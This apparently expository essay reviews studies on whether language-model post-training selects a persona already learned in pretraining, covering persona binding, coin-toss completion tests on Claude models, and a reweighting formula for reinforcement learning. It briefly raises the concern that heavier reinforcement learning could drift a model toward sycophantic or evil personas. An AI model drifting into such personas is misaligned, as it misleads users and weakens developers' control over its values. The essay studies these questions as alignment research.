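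These were small models, with 3 billion parameters. In a version with 1.7 billion, the early comments brought an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take the larger advantage in the larger model as a sign that the method will do more as models grow. That is possible, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Minder and colleagues also inferred choices from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

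One of their checks tested whether a persona was there before fine-tuning. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then counted how often the finished model still cited that article. Averaged over five articles, the version with early comments cited the removed article 21 per cent as often as it did when fine-tuned on the full data. The untreated version never cited it. Since fine-tuning had not taught those citations, they must have come from pretraining.

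But early comments alone did not produce the better choices on dilemmas. The fine-tuning examples also had to be written in the voice of the persona from pretraining. With ordinary answers, most of the advantage was missing. Minder and colleagues call this connection persona binding. It is the same kind of interaction as a police course that works only on certain recruits.

Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining, but they showed this only for one recipe of supervised fine-tuning on small models. They did not use reinforcement learning, and they say it is an open question whether the persona would survive it. When they continued training on chemistry lessons, all the models became less aligned with the constitution, though the ones with early comments remained more aligned than the others.

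### Signs of something new

The tests so far check for the persona in the base model. A test can also check for traces of post-training outside the assistant's own replies, where the selection account does not obviously predict them.

Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped it just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose one of the tasks, such as a probability problem, and avoid the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model then had to finish the user's message, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. In that example it wrote "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, with the tasks and the sides of the coin varied, it consistently gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model usually stayed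 close to 50 per cent.

This comparison is unusually well controlled because the base model and the trained model received the same text. It shows that post-training changed how the model predicts events that the Assistant doesn't control. This result counts against the strictest version of the selection account, in which the trained model still only predicts text. The human equivalent would be finding that an officer's work had changed how he sees things off duty.

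It is much less clear that the model has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues offer three readings. The underlying model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. There may also be a more mundane explanation. Post-training makes harmful text less probable, and "tails" leads to a harmful request. If all the avoided tasks were harmful, like the one in the example, the model might avoid "tails" because post-training made the text that would follow it less probable. Researchers could check this by using two harmless tasks, one that the model tends to choose and a tedious one that it tends not to choose.

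The leak also has limits. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file, as a base model might. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it always changed the subject.

More evidence comes from the features that post-trained models have and their base models lack. These often concern refusals, false claims by the user or questions about the model's emotions. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, they made up under 1 per cent of the features. The low share is weak evidence that the persona was already there, because one feature that controls when the model refuses could matter more to its character than thousands that represent facts about geography. Marks and colleagues say they can't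 yet tell whether the new features extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch.

### Separating the kind of training from the amount

Kokotajlo expects a persona to drift further as developers do more reinforcement learning. The studies above mostly compare kinds of training rather than amounts of reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, for instance, DPO caused most of the reduction in the effect of steering, and reinforcement learning, which came last, reduced it only slightly more. But that reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, which puts little direct pressure on evil or sycophancy.

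It can still put indirect pressure on character. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, extend the reweighting formula to a model that earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that can answer in several styles. The share of each style after training is then

trained share ∝ starting share × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × success rate]

Suppose a model initially answers half the time as a careful teacher, who is right in 50 per cent of cases, and half the time as a guessing child, who is right in 5 per cent. With β at 0.1, the terms in brackets are about 11,000 and 1,100, so after training the model answers as the teacher 91 per cent of the time, even though training never rewarded it for sounding like one.

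Oh and colleagues trained copies of one starting checkpoint in different ways, with matched budgets, and scored how well each stayed in character during role-play. The score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after reinforcement learning on maths problems, and to 2.53 after supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers put a randomly chosen persona in front of each maths problem during reinforcement learning, the score rose to 3.41 instead.

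Bhatia and colleagues' test with a looser penalty comes closer to Kokotajlo's question because it let reinforcement learning move the model further. But they did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning.

To test the effect of the amount of training directly, researchers could run the same reinforcement learning on one base model for much longer than usual, saving a checkpoint each time the total doubled. They would give the base model and every checkpoint the same prompts, including some outside the chat format, and record how often each model wrote as each of several characters. If a persona appears in only one base-model reply in 100,000, researchers would need to read about 300,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.
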